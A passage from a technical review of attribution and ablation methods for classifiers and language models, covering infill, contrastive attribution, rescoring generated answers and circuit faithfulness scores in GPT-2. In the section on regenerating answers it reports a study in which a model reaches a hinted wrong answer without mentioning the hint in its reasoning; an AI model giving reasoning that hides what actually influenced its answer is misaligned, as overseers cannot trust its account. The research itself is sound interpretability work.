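One way to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs is to train the model on them. Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which adds to each training batch a second copy of every text with most of its words removed and the label unchanged. The model learns to predict the label from the remaining words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the removal operators they retrained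 with.

Retraining also made the explanations look worse on standard tests that remove the top-ranked words. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the best sets of words found by random search lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points but a retrained model's by only 32. Hase and colleagues infer that much of the ordinary model's higher score reflects how easily unfamiliar inputs push a model's confidence to an extreme. It would therefore be a mistake to choose the ordinary model because it seems easier to explain.

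They can't guarantee that retraining removes all influence of the random starting weights. Retraining also produces a different model, as their reply to Hooker and colleagues implies. This works for a developer who will deploy the retrained model, but not for an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation and doesn't change the original network. MCal replaces the network's raw class scores z for an altered input with Wz + b. It fits the matrix W and the vector b to make the corrected prediction match the network's prediction for the intact input as closely as possible. With two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total. The bias caused by removing features depends on how many are removed, so they recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion. On the brain scans, MCal improved the rankings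 from LIME and SHAP on a test of whether the top-ranked patches are enough to preserve the prediction.

MCal uses only the network's final scores, so if the network gives two altered scans the same scores, their corrected scores will also be the same. The resulting attributions explain the network together with its correction.

### When infill puts the evidence back

Realistic infill seems to avoid these problems, because the altered text looks like ordinary text. In 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed Input Marginalization, which replaces a word with words that are likely in that position according to BERT and averages the classifier's output over them. They reported that this gave more accurate attributions than replacing the word with a placeholder.

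Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a flaw in the method. One of the likely words is the original. If BERT gives it probability p, and the classifier's average output for the other words is f̄, the drop in the output is

$$f(x) - \bigl[p\,f(x) + (1-p)\,\bar f\,\bigr] = (1-p)\bigl(f(x) - \bar f\,\bigr)$$

In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979. Even if every replacement word cut the classifier's output from 0.9 to 0.1, the average drop, weighted by BERT's probabilities, would be only 0.017. The method reports log odds instead of probabilities, but the original word's high probability still shrinks the attribution. When Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, the attributions to such highly predictable words stayed near zero, so in these cases the score reflects BERT's predictions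 rather than the classifier's behaviour.

This is conditional replacement applied to words. An attribution near zero is a fair measure of how much information "stepping" adds to the rest of the sentence, but it can be badly wrong about whether the classifier uses the word.

Pham and colleagues also found that the original evidence for the method came from a biased test. The table shows the classifier's confidence on two versions of the usual removal test, one that deletes the top-ranked words and one that replaces them using BERT. Lower numbers are better.

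| Dataset and test | Input Marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, test deletes words | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, test uses BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, test deletes words | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, test uses BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better when the test removes words the same way the method does. Pham and colleagues therefore used tests that retrain the classifier after removing the top-ranked words. Deletion did significantly better in one of these comparisons, and the rest showed no significant difference. Deletion also agreed better with the words that people had marked as important. The researchers found no evidence that infill is better than deletion when removing one word at a time, though their results don't show that it is always less accurate. One reason is that deleting a single word hardly affects the classifier's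 accuracy, which leaves little for realistic infill to improve.

The result changed when many words were missing, as in LIME, which removes about half of the words at once and usually makes the text ungrammatical. Filling these gaps with BERT consistently improved LIME's rankings on the retraining tests, although not their agreement with people's choices. So infill seems more useful when an operator removes a lot of text, and riskier when enough context remains to predict the missing word.

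*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a chatbot's prompt. It averages the probability of the original response over every token that could stand in a given position, weighting each token by the probability the language model gives it in that context. The actual token's score is the logarithm of the response's probability with that token divided by this average. The method needs no separate infill model, but predictable tokens still score low. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.98, its score can't exceed log(1/0.98), or about 0.02. The paper also reports how uncertain the model is about each token, which helps a reader spot tokens that score low for this reason.

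Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh give their editors a target label so that the edits don't restore the original evidence. The editor takes the sentence with its top-ranked words masked, along with the model's second-choice label, and generates a version intended to get that label. They raise the share of masked words from 10% to at most 50%, stopping when the prediction flips, and regard an attribution method as more faithful if fewer words must be masked to flip it.

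On film reviews, ranking words by the size of the gradient worked best for the fine-tuned model, requiring about 34% of the words, compared with about 45% for a random ranking. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than random. The attribution methods ranked similarly under all the operators for the fine-tuned model. For the instruction model, only the editors produced closely similar rankings, while those from deletion, placeholder tokens and the attention mask had little in common. However, the editors show the effect of replacing information with a specific alternative, not the effect of its absence. They may also succeed by exploiting a quirk of the model rather than by changing the meaning.

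### Infill in images

Image inpainting has the same weakness. If an operator removes a patch of a zebra's flank, a good inpainting model will paint stripes there. Each patch may then get a score near zero, even if the classifier relies on stripes. Removing the whole animal avoids this, but the result depends on what the inpainting model puts in its place.

Inpainting is still attractive where black squares would look unrealistic. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applies it to ecological monitoring and cites medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. Replacing lesions this way gives the attribution a clear meaning, because it compares a diseased scan with a healthy one rather than with a scan that lacks information.

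*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) names two further risks of inpainting. The generator's learned biases affect what it puts in the masked area, and it may alter parts of the picture outside the mask. The study removed objects from scenes to compare how people and vision-language models describe them. It then repeated the work with an older kind of inpainting model, which has different biases and sometimes leaves visible flaws, and the main difference between people and models remained. Anyone who uses inpainting for attributions can run the same check on a sample of images, and can find changes outside the mask by subtracting the original image from the altered one.

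### Failures and their signs

| Operator | What can go wrong | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Black or average colour | The patch is evidence for a class | A fully covered image gets a confident label, or one class becomes more common as more patches are covered |
| Black baseline in Integrated Gradients | Black pixels get zero | The map is blank wherever the image is black |
| Noise | The added texture affects the output | Scores change with the noise sample or its strength |
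| Blur | Coarse shapes and colours remain | The fully blurred image keeps its label |
| Image infill | The evidence returns, or other parts change | The removed object reappears, pixels outside the mask differ, or a second generator gives different scores |
| Deleting words | Grammar breaks | The model finds the altered text highly improbable |
| Mask or padding token | The token is unfamiliar or has a meaning of its own | A fully masked text gets a confident label, or retraining with a new random seed changes the scores |
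| Zero embedding | The vector matches no real word | Accuracy drops sharply when a few random words are removed |
| Random words or letters | Random content resembles a class | Fully random input scores as high as real examples |
| Language-model infill | The original word returns | Predictable words score near zero even after the classifier's weights are randomised |
| Replacing single letters | The tokenizer divides the text differently | The token count changes |

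## Explaining generated text: the output, the alternative and what is held fixed

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it takes the prompt and the tokens generated so far as input, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and selects one. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step as a separate classification whose input is one token longer than the last. A ten-token answer therefore consists of ten outputs, and each of the first nine is also part of the input to the steps after it.

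To define an explanation, the user has to specify two prompts and also say whether the question concerns one word, the whole answer, or the model's preference for this answer over another. The words the model has already written can be treated either as causes or as background that is held fixed.

### Five choices

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five things to specify, which together make up an "Attribution Contract": the score, what stays fixed, the target output, the generation process, and the features eligible for credit. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The table sets out three questions about this translation.

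| | Next word | Next word, prompt only | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "noir" | Log-probability of "Le chien est noir" |
| Held fixed | Nothing | "Le chien est" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Target output | "noir" | "noir" | "Le chien est noir" |
| Process | Left to right | Left to right | Left to right |
| Eligible features | Prompt and "Le chien est" | Prompt | Prompt |

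Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est" under the first setting, because it helps the model predict what comes next, and to "black" under the second. The third setting adds up the log-probabilities of all the French words, so "dog" can also get credit for "chien". The process matters more for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several rounds and have no fixed next word.

Words that stay fixed are still part of the model's input, but the attribution method doesn't vary them. The French words are the same in the reference and the factual input, so their attribution is zero.

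Holding the earlier output words fixed can hide some of the prompt's influence. If a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", changing "dog" to "table" should change the full translation to "La table est noire", with a feminine ending on the adjective. But if "Le chien est" stays in place, "noir" will probably remain the most likely next word, so "dog" gets almost no credit for it. The English noun affects the adjective's ending through the earlier French words, which are held fixed here.

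The five choices also don't specify the reference prompt. If the reference is "The dog is white", only the word "black" differs, so "black" gets all the credit. If the reference is blank, the instruction to translate into French can also get credit for the sentence. A complete description needs both the contract and the removal operator.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen tested these choices on OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, with 120 questions from a public dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients with zero embeddings as the reference. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template's tokens 36%.

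A reader of these numbers might conclude that the question mattered less than the model's own words. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and most of the credit for it goes to the preceding words of the summary. The source document may still have led the model to write those words. To find out which part of the document contributed, the user has to restrict attribution to the document.

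The 29% may well be higher for longer answers. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that the prompt gets most of the attribution early and midway through a continuation, while the share going to the model's own text grows steadily.

Nguyen also changed one choice at a time and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

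| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of top five |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier words eligible or held fixed | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Logit or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. The last three changes matter even though all three scores describe the same token. If a word in the prompt raises every token's logit by the same amount, it raises the logit of "noir" without making "noir" any more probable. Probability and log-probability lead to different rankings because probability gives more weight to the points on the Integrated Gradients path where the token is already likely.

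Some of the reordering may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients attributions should add up to the change in score, but on 60 of these questions the median error was 47% even with 200 steps. The model switches between experts along the path, which makes the output jump in ways the gradient doesn't capture. Keeping the same experts throughout reduced the error to 17%. The rankings still contained useful information, since they beat random rankings on a deletion test for 91% of the target tokens.

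### Why this word rather than that one

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied the question "why this rather than that?" to language models. One example is why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give the most credit to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". That helps explain the "-ing" ending, but not why the model chose this verb.

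They therefore explain the difference between the produced token a and a contrast token b. If q is the model's score for a token and x₋ᵢ is the input without word i, the contribution of that word is

$$\bigl[q(a \mid x) - q(a \mid x_{-i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(b \mid x) - q(b \mid x_{-i})\bigr]$$

Suppose that removing a word lowers the logits of three verbs by these amounts:

| Word removed | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" rather than "crying" | "barking" rather than "walking" |
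|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| from | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

"From" matters most for explaining "barking" on its own, but not at all for explaining why the verb is "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking". "Dog" explains why it isn't "crying", and "stop" explains why it isn't "walking".

A contrast also removes one of the ambiguities that Nguyen found. Anything that raises all the logits equally cancels out, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

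Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences where grammar determines which word explains the choice of another. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" explains why the last word isn't "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified such words better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random numbers. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) found no difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations in text classification. The results are compatible because a classifier chooses among a few labels, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

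### When there is no contrast token

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrastive attribution to study the mistakes of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the answer went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, which people then checked. The researchers also needed a contrast token that would correct the answer when it replaced the wrong one. They searched the model's ten likeliest tokens, then those of a larger model, and finally chose one by hand if neither search worked. They also required a logit difference above 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely as the contrast token.

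They used AttnLRP to divide that difference among the input tokens by passing it back through the network layer by layer. AttnLRP is a modified form of Input×Gradient and, like it, has no setting for a reference input.

Most failures did not survive the selection:

| Benchmark | Failures | Usable | Lost for lack of a contrast token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
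| GAIA2 (long tasks with tools) | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

These percentages are approximate, because the stage-by-stage losses that the paper lists for IFEval would leave 13.5% of the cases rather than 20.8%. The usable cases are mistakes that changing one token could repair. A plan that goes wrong gradually over several sentences would rarely qualify, and Tan and colleagues leave such errors to future work.

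In one usable case, the models had to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. The smallest model writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should count against the comma, but it hardly does in this model, while it clearly does in a larger one. Tan and colleagues found that giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The input scores were enough to reveal a pattern in most usable cases, except on MATH, where many failures stayed unexplained. These are human judgements, though. Before two annotators discussed their definitions, they agreed on whether the scores explained a failure in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

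Tan and colleagues tested whether the explanation depended heavily on the contrast token, which would make even the usable cases doubtful. They tried three other contrast tokens in each of 12 randomly chosen cases. On average, 7.51 of the ten tokens that most favoured the mistake stayed in the top ten. Tan and colleagues suggest that a looser rule for choosing contrast tokens might work.

That is encouraging but weak evidence. Twelve cases can't represent four very different benchmarks, and all of them already had a contrast token, so they provide little evidence about the failures that had none. Some overlap is also inevitable because the wrong token's logit is part of every difference. Most importantly, the check counts only tokens that favoured the mistake. In the comma example, the key word should have opposed the mistake, and the attributions of such words probably depend more on the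 contrast. Yin and Neubig's example shows that two reasonable contrasts can have different explanations.

### Rescoring the original answer

To explain a whole passage, a method can change the prompt, keep the original answer, and measure how probable that answer has become. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, masks the chosen prompt tokens and scores the same passage with the same preceding words. The usual score for an answer y of T tokens is its average log-probability:

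$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here y₍<t₎ stands for the tokens before position t. Dividing by T doesn't affect the ranking of the prompt's parts for a single answer, but it matters when comparing two answers of different lengths. For example, three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of 0.125, while ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have 0.107, so the total favours the short answer and the average favours the long one. *Recompute or Reuse* (2026) uses the average for this reason.

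Rescoring can even help find what an answer leaves out. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact by replacing that fact in the source. If the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, the method changes this to two thirds, one half or one third, and averages the effects on the summary's score. A summary that mentions "nearly three quarters" should become less probable, while the probability of one that says only "a large share" should change less. Each comparison changes only one fact, so there is no credit to divide among several facts.

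They built 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with the fact and one without, and scored them with four language models. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen summary without its fact looks more like an omission than a randomly chosen summary with its fact. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Change to the source | Range over four models |
|---|---|
| Up to three alternatives, averaged | 0.764–0.825 |
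| One alternative | 0.713–0.779 |
| An alternative meant for another item | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleting the fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| One alternative, minus the effect of a paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

The best method that only compares texts scored 0.640. The third and fifth rows show that the change has to affect the right fact. But deleting the fact works about as well as replacing it with one alternative, so these results don't show that a realistic replacement is better.

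The last row is the most worrying, because rewording the fact without changing its meaning also affects the summary's score, and subtracting that effect removes most of the advantage over guessing. A likely reason is that summaries with the fact often repeat the source's exact words, so any rewording makes them less probable. Subtracting a second noisy measurement would lower the result somewhat anyway. Karkehabadi and colleagues accept that their score partly measures wording. They also found construction errors in 12 of the pairs, but leaving these out hardly changed the results for averaged alternatives.

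A low score after rescoring doesn't prove that a source is irrelevant, because the model may already have learned what the source says. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on some of the documents that they later put in the prompt. Three of the four attribution methods they tested score passages by the probability of the response, and these three gave lower scores after the training. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, but the methods seem to measure only how much the response depends on having the document in the prompt. If the model would have given the same answer without the document, a score near zero is correct by that measure, but a reader looking for supporting evidence could wrongly discard the document.

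### Generating a new answer

Instead of rescoring the original text after changing the prompt, one can let the model write a new answer. The two methods can give different results. If a change lowers the probability of the original word from 0.9 to 0.6, rescoring shows a drop, but a model that always picks the most likely word will still write that word. If the new answer rephrases the original, rescoring may show a large drop even though the meaning hasn't changed.

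*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares regenerating with rescoring on summaries and answers to questions. Its regenerating methods measure how similar the new text is to the original, so they also work for models that don't provide probabilities. Rescoring ranked the parts of the input clearly differently from the other methods and did well on every measure used to test the rankings, so the paper recommends it where probabilities are available. However, when 88 machine-learning practitioners compared explanations of summaries, more of them thought a similarity-based method explained the model better. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports both kinds of test, which is sensible when the purpose isn't settled.

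Most models sample their words at random, so a regenerated answer can differ from the original even if the prompt hasn't changed. One remedy is to generate many answers to each prompt and compare how often each outcome occurs. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) instead reuses the random numbers behind the original answer, so that a sampled token changes only if the new prompt has made it less likely relative to some other token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the same idea to work out how a particular sentence would have read after a change to the model.

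A model that regenerates its text can also restore what was removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed a sentence from the reasoning a model writes before answering and generated the rest 100 times, but the same idea often came back later in different words. To measure the idea's full effect, they kept resampling until it no longer reappeared. Replacement sentences generated by the model at that point also changed its decisions more than handwritten ones, which it often ignored or soon overrode.

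Their experiment with hints shows how much an attribution can depend on what is held fixed. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they chose reasoning from the model that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept only the beginning of the reasoning, and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. An attribution that held all the reasoning fixed would therefore understate the hint's influence, because the hint had already affected the reasoning.

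## Replacing activations inside a network

So far the features have been parts of the input. To learn how a network computes its output, researchers also attribute that output to internal components, such as attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another. A component's output on a given input is its activation. To measure a component's contribution, researchers perform an ablation, replacing its activation with another value and observing how the network's output changes. The result depends on the replacement value, just as it does for an applicant's income.

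A circuit is a subset of a network's components, sometimes with the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described a much-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

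Their circuit contains 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues tested whether these heads are enough by ablating the rest and measuring how much of the gap between the two names' logits remained.

### Five replacements for one activation

To ablate one name mover head, we need a second sentence with the same structure, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". We run the model on this sentence and store the head's activation at the last word. Then we run the model on the sentence about John and Mary, but replace the head's activation at the last word with the stored one. The later layers compute as usual from the altered values. The fall in Mary's lead over John measures the head's contribution relative to what it would have contributed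 on the second sentence.

This is counterfactual-prompt ablation, and there are at least four alternatives. Real activations are long lists of numbers, but suppose this one has only two. The first is how strongly the head promotes a name as the next word, and the second is how strongly it favours Mary over John. On the original sentence, the activation is (5, 3).

| Ablation | What replaces the activation | Value in the example |
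|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | (0, 0) |
| Mean | The head's average activation over many sentences of this type | (5, 0) |
| Resample | Its activation on a randomly drawn sentence | (5, −3), if Mary buys the flowers in that sentence |
| Counterfactual prompt | Its activation on the matched sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi | (5, 0) |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to normal on average | Found by training |

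If the second number feeds directly into the logits, Mary's lead over John falls by 3 under zero, mean and counterfactual-prompt ablation, but by 6 under this resample ablation. Zero ablation also removes the signal that a name should come next. Removing that signal makes "Mary" less probable but may not change the lead, because both names' logits fall by the same amount.

Papers use these terms differently. Some also use "resample ablation" or "activation patching" when the replacement comes from a matched prompt, so readers need to check which prompt supplied it.

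Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation of earlier ones. They used mean ablation instead, averaging over sentences with three different names, because averaging over the original type of sentence would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which helps with the task. They averaged separately for each sentence template so that the ablation would not remove information about grammar.

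### Removing information without adding any

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can damage a model's output. Deletion removes information about the input, such as the head's support for Mary. "Spoofing" inserts misleading information, such as support for John, or a combination of signals that the later layers never met in training. To measure a component's importance, they want as little spoofing as possible. Their solution is to replace the activation of component A with the constant

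$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[L\bigl(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M_A(x, a) is its output when the activation of A is set to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average L than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation use constants, so their average L can't be lower. Resample ablation uses random values, so its average L is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the best constant's.

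For the median component in the indirect-object task, optimal ablation caused 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 89% as much as counterfactual prompts. Its ranking of components was also the closest to that from counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Its practical advantage is that it doesn't require matched prompts, which are difficult to write for behaviour less structured than this task.

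Under Li and Janson's definition, all the extra damage from the other constants and random values is due to spoofing. In the example, the best constant can preserve the head's signal to produce a name, because a constant 5 reveals nothing about any particular sentence. Zero ablation removes this signal. Li and Janson would count the resulting damage as spoofing, but someone who wants to know how the model comes to produce a name at all would count it as part of the head's contribution.

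They also argue that optimal ablation is better for judging whole circuits. Under the other methods, automatic searches found circuits for this task that were smaller than the human-made one and did 84–85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size did only 29% less. This smaller gap favours optimal ablation if the human-made circuit is close to right. That is plausible given how carefully it was made, but it is also what a circuit test is supposed to determine.

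Changing the replacement value doesn't stop the rest of the network from compensating. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers that copy the name to the output only when researchers ablate the regular ones. Ablating a regular name mover can therefore make it look less important than it normally is.

### What a prompt pair hides

Swapping activations between a matched pair of prompts identifies only the components whose activations differ between the two. If a head promotes names equally strongly in both prompts, swapping its activations changes nothing, even if the model couldn't produce a name without it. Input features that two inputs share get zero attribution for the same reason.

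*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from small models trained on Python code, with most of their weights fixed at zero to make circuits easier to find. In one task, the model predicts whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable's name, depending on whether the program defined the variable as a set or a string. The model copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines the variable, then uses the name to look up the type. The two prompts in each pair define the variable as different types but give it the same name, so patching activations from one prompt into the other leaves the name intact. The part of the circuit that copies the name therefore appears unnecessary.

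Gao and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over all the training data. This removes the variable's name, so the components that copy it have to be in the circuit. They report that mean ablation gave much more complete circuits than activation patching. In early experiments, patching made it easier to get good scores but produced circuits they found unsatisfying. They give no figures for this comparison, but the variable-name example explains why good scores should be easier to get with patching, which leaves useful information in place.

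The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over indirect-object sentences keeps the signal that a name should come next, because every such sentence needs one, while an average over ordinary text would mostly remove it. Even a broad average preserves whatever is the same across all inputs. In another of these models, the head that matches quotation marks uses a nearly constant query to search the earlier text. Fixing this query at a constant across the training data raised the model's loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Mean ablation also substitutes a constant, so it would make the query seem less necessary than it is.

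Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test. A stricter test would require the model to keep working when the supposedly irrelevant components take any value they had in training, and this was much harder for their circuits to pass. When they instead ablated the circuit and left everything else in place, performance collapsed.

When a connection carries the same values for every input, the ablation method can change which circuit counts as correct. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny network compiled from a program, so its mechanism is known. At each position, the network outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces these positions with identical ones, so a circuit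 can omit the connection, but zero ablation destroys them, so the circuit must include it.

An earlier study searched for this circuit with resample ablation but graded the results against the circuit required by zero ablation, and none of its three search algorithms seemed to recover the circuit fully. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation for both the search and the grading, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

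### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

The faithfulness of a circuit is how closely the network's behaviour with everything else ablated matches its normal behaviour. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation method:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, attention heads, neurons or learned features |
| Type of component | A component's whole output (a node), what it passes to one other component (an edge), or a complete path from input to output |
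| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or random noise |
| Token positions | Every position, or only some |
| Direction | Disrupt a run on the original prompt, or restore the original activations in a run on an altered prompt |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

For the indirect-object circuit, the usual score is the percentage of the full model's lead for the right name that remains after ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges instead of nodes. The median was well over 100% when they ablated edges at the specified token positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, so the circuit's lead for the right name was larger than the full model's. Scores were lower when they ablated at every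 position or used resample ablation instead of mean ablation, although for edges the difference between resample and mean ablation could have been chance.

Two smaller changes also raised the score: averaging the replacement activations over more sentences, and computing a percentage for each sentence before averaging. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one sentence and 1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100%. Computing the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

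Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's lead was close to zero. So a circuit can match the model on average but behave quite differently on many of the sentences it is supposed to explain.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. They suggest zero ablation for a circuit that should include the decision to produce a name, and mean ablation for one that only has to choose the right name. This is good advice, but researchers have less freedom in some choices. For example, if they describe a circuit as a set of edges, they should test it by ablating edges.

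### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Differences in faithfulness scores would matter less if the better of two circuits always scored higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four tasks for which researchers had already found circuits in small language models, and on ten benchmark models with known mechanisms.

They created up to 180 alternatives to each known circuit, which they call the reference. In each alternative, they replaced between one component and 75% of the reference's components with the same number from elsewhere in the network. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, so none could do better just by keeping more of the network.

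They scored every circuit twice. Its faithfulness, F, is how close its output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 validation prompts, under resample, mean or zero ablation. Its behaviour, Q, is how often it gives the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts. The exception is Greater-Than, where the model has to complete the end year of an event, and any year later than the start counts as correct. If B is the circuit with better behaviour and W the one with worse, the faithfulness score misranks them when

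$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(B) < F(W)$$

The table gives the percentage of pairs that faithfulness misranked on the four language-model tasks. The first number in each cell is for pairs of the reference and an alternative, and the second is for pairs of two alternatives.

| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 4.4 / 6.1 | 33.9 / 24.7 | 3.9 / 19.5 |
| Greater-Than | 1.7 / 4.4 | 1.7 / 6.2 | 55.6 / 53.4 |
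| Python docstrings | 8.7 / 5.6 | 14.0 / 12.7 | 29.3 / 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 5.8 / 7.8 | 15.8 / 20.2 | 5.8 / 33.8 |

On the Greater-Than task, zero ablation picked the better of two circuits less than half the time. When it picked wrongly, the chosen circuit's behaviour was on average 25.5 percentage points worse than the other's.

The table doesn't show that either mean ablation or zero ablation is generally better. On the indirect-object task, mean ablation misranked the reference far more often than zero ablation when Geng and colleagues measured faithfulness by the whole set of output probabilities. When they measured it by the right name's lead instead, with the same circuits and prompts, the error rate was 5% for mean ablation and 79% for zero ablation.

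They also compared circuits found by four automatic search methods. Under resample ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs on the language-model tasks, depending on the search method. Most of these errors were small. The median difference in behaviour was 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by 5 points or more. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three different sets of replacement activations, so on most of these tasks 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. Many of these pairs may be so close that a different sample of prompts would reverse their order. Zero ablation's errors on the edited circuits, with a median difference of 14 points, are much too large to explain this way.

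Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from those outside it, and ablation changes these signals. A circuit can then score well because it is robust to the replacements, not because it does what the full model does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the automatic searches, each with a difference in behaviour of at least half a point and an error that occurred on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's normal signals on some connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. In 96 pairs, they found a set of connections whose restoration put the better circuit ahead on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring roughly 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

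This shows that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that distorted signals caused the original errors, because the search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair without matched random controls. Checking each success on new prompts rules out chance success on the validation prompts, but close rankings might flip under almost any disturbance. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often it reverses a correct ranking.

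### A yardstick that also resamples

The measure of behaviour is open to objection. A circuit can't produce an answer without some value for the activations outside it, and Geng and colleagues always supplied those values by resampling. When they report that zero ablation misranked a pair, they have shown only that zero ablation and resampling rank that pair differently.

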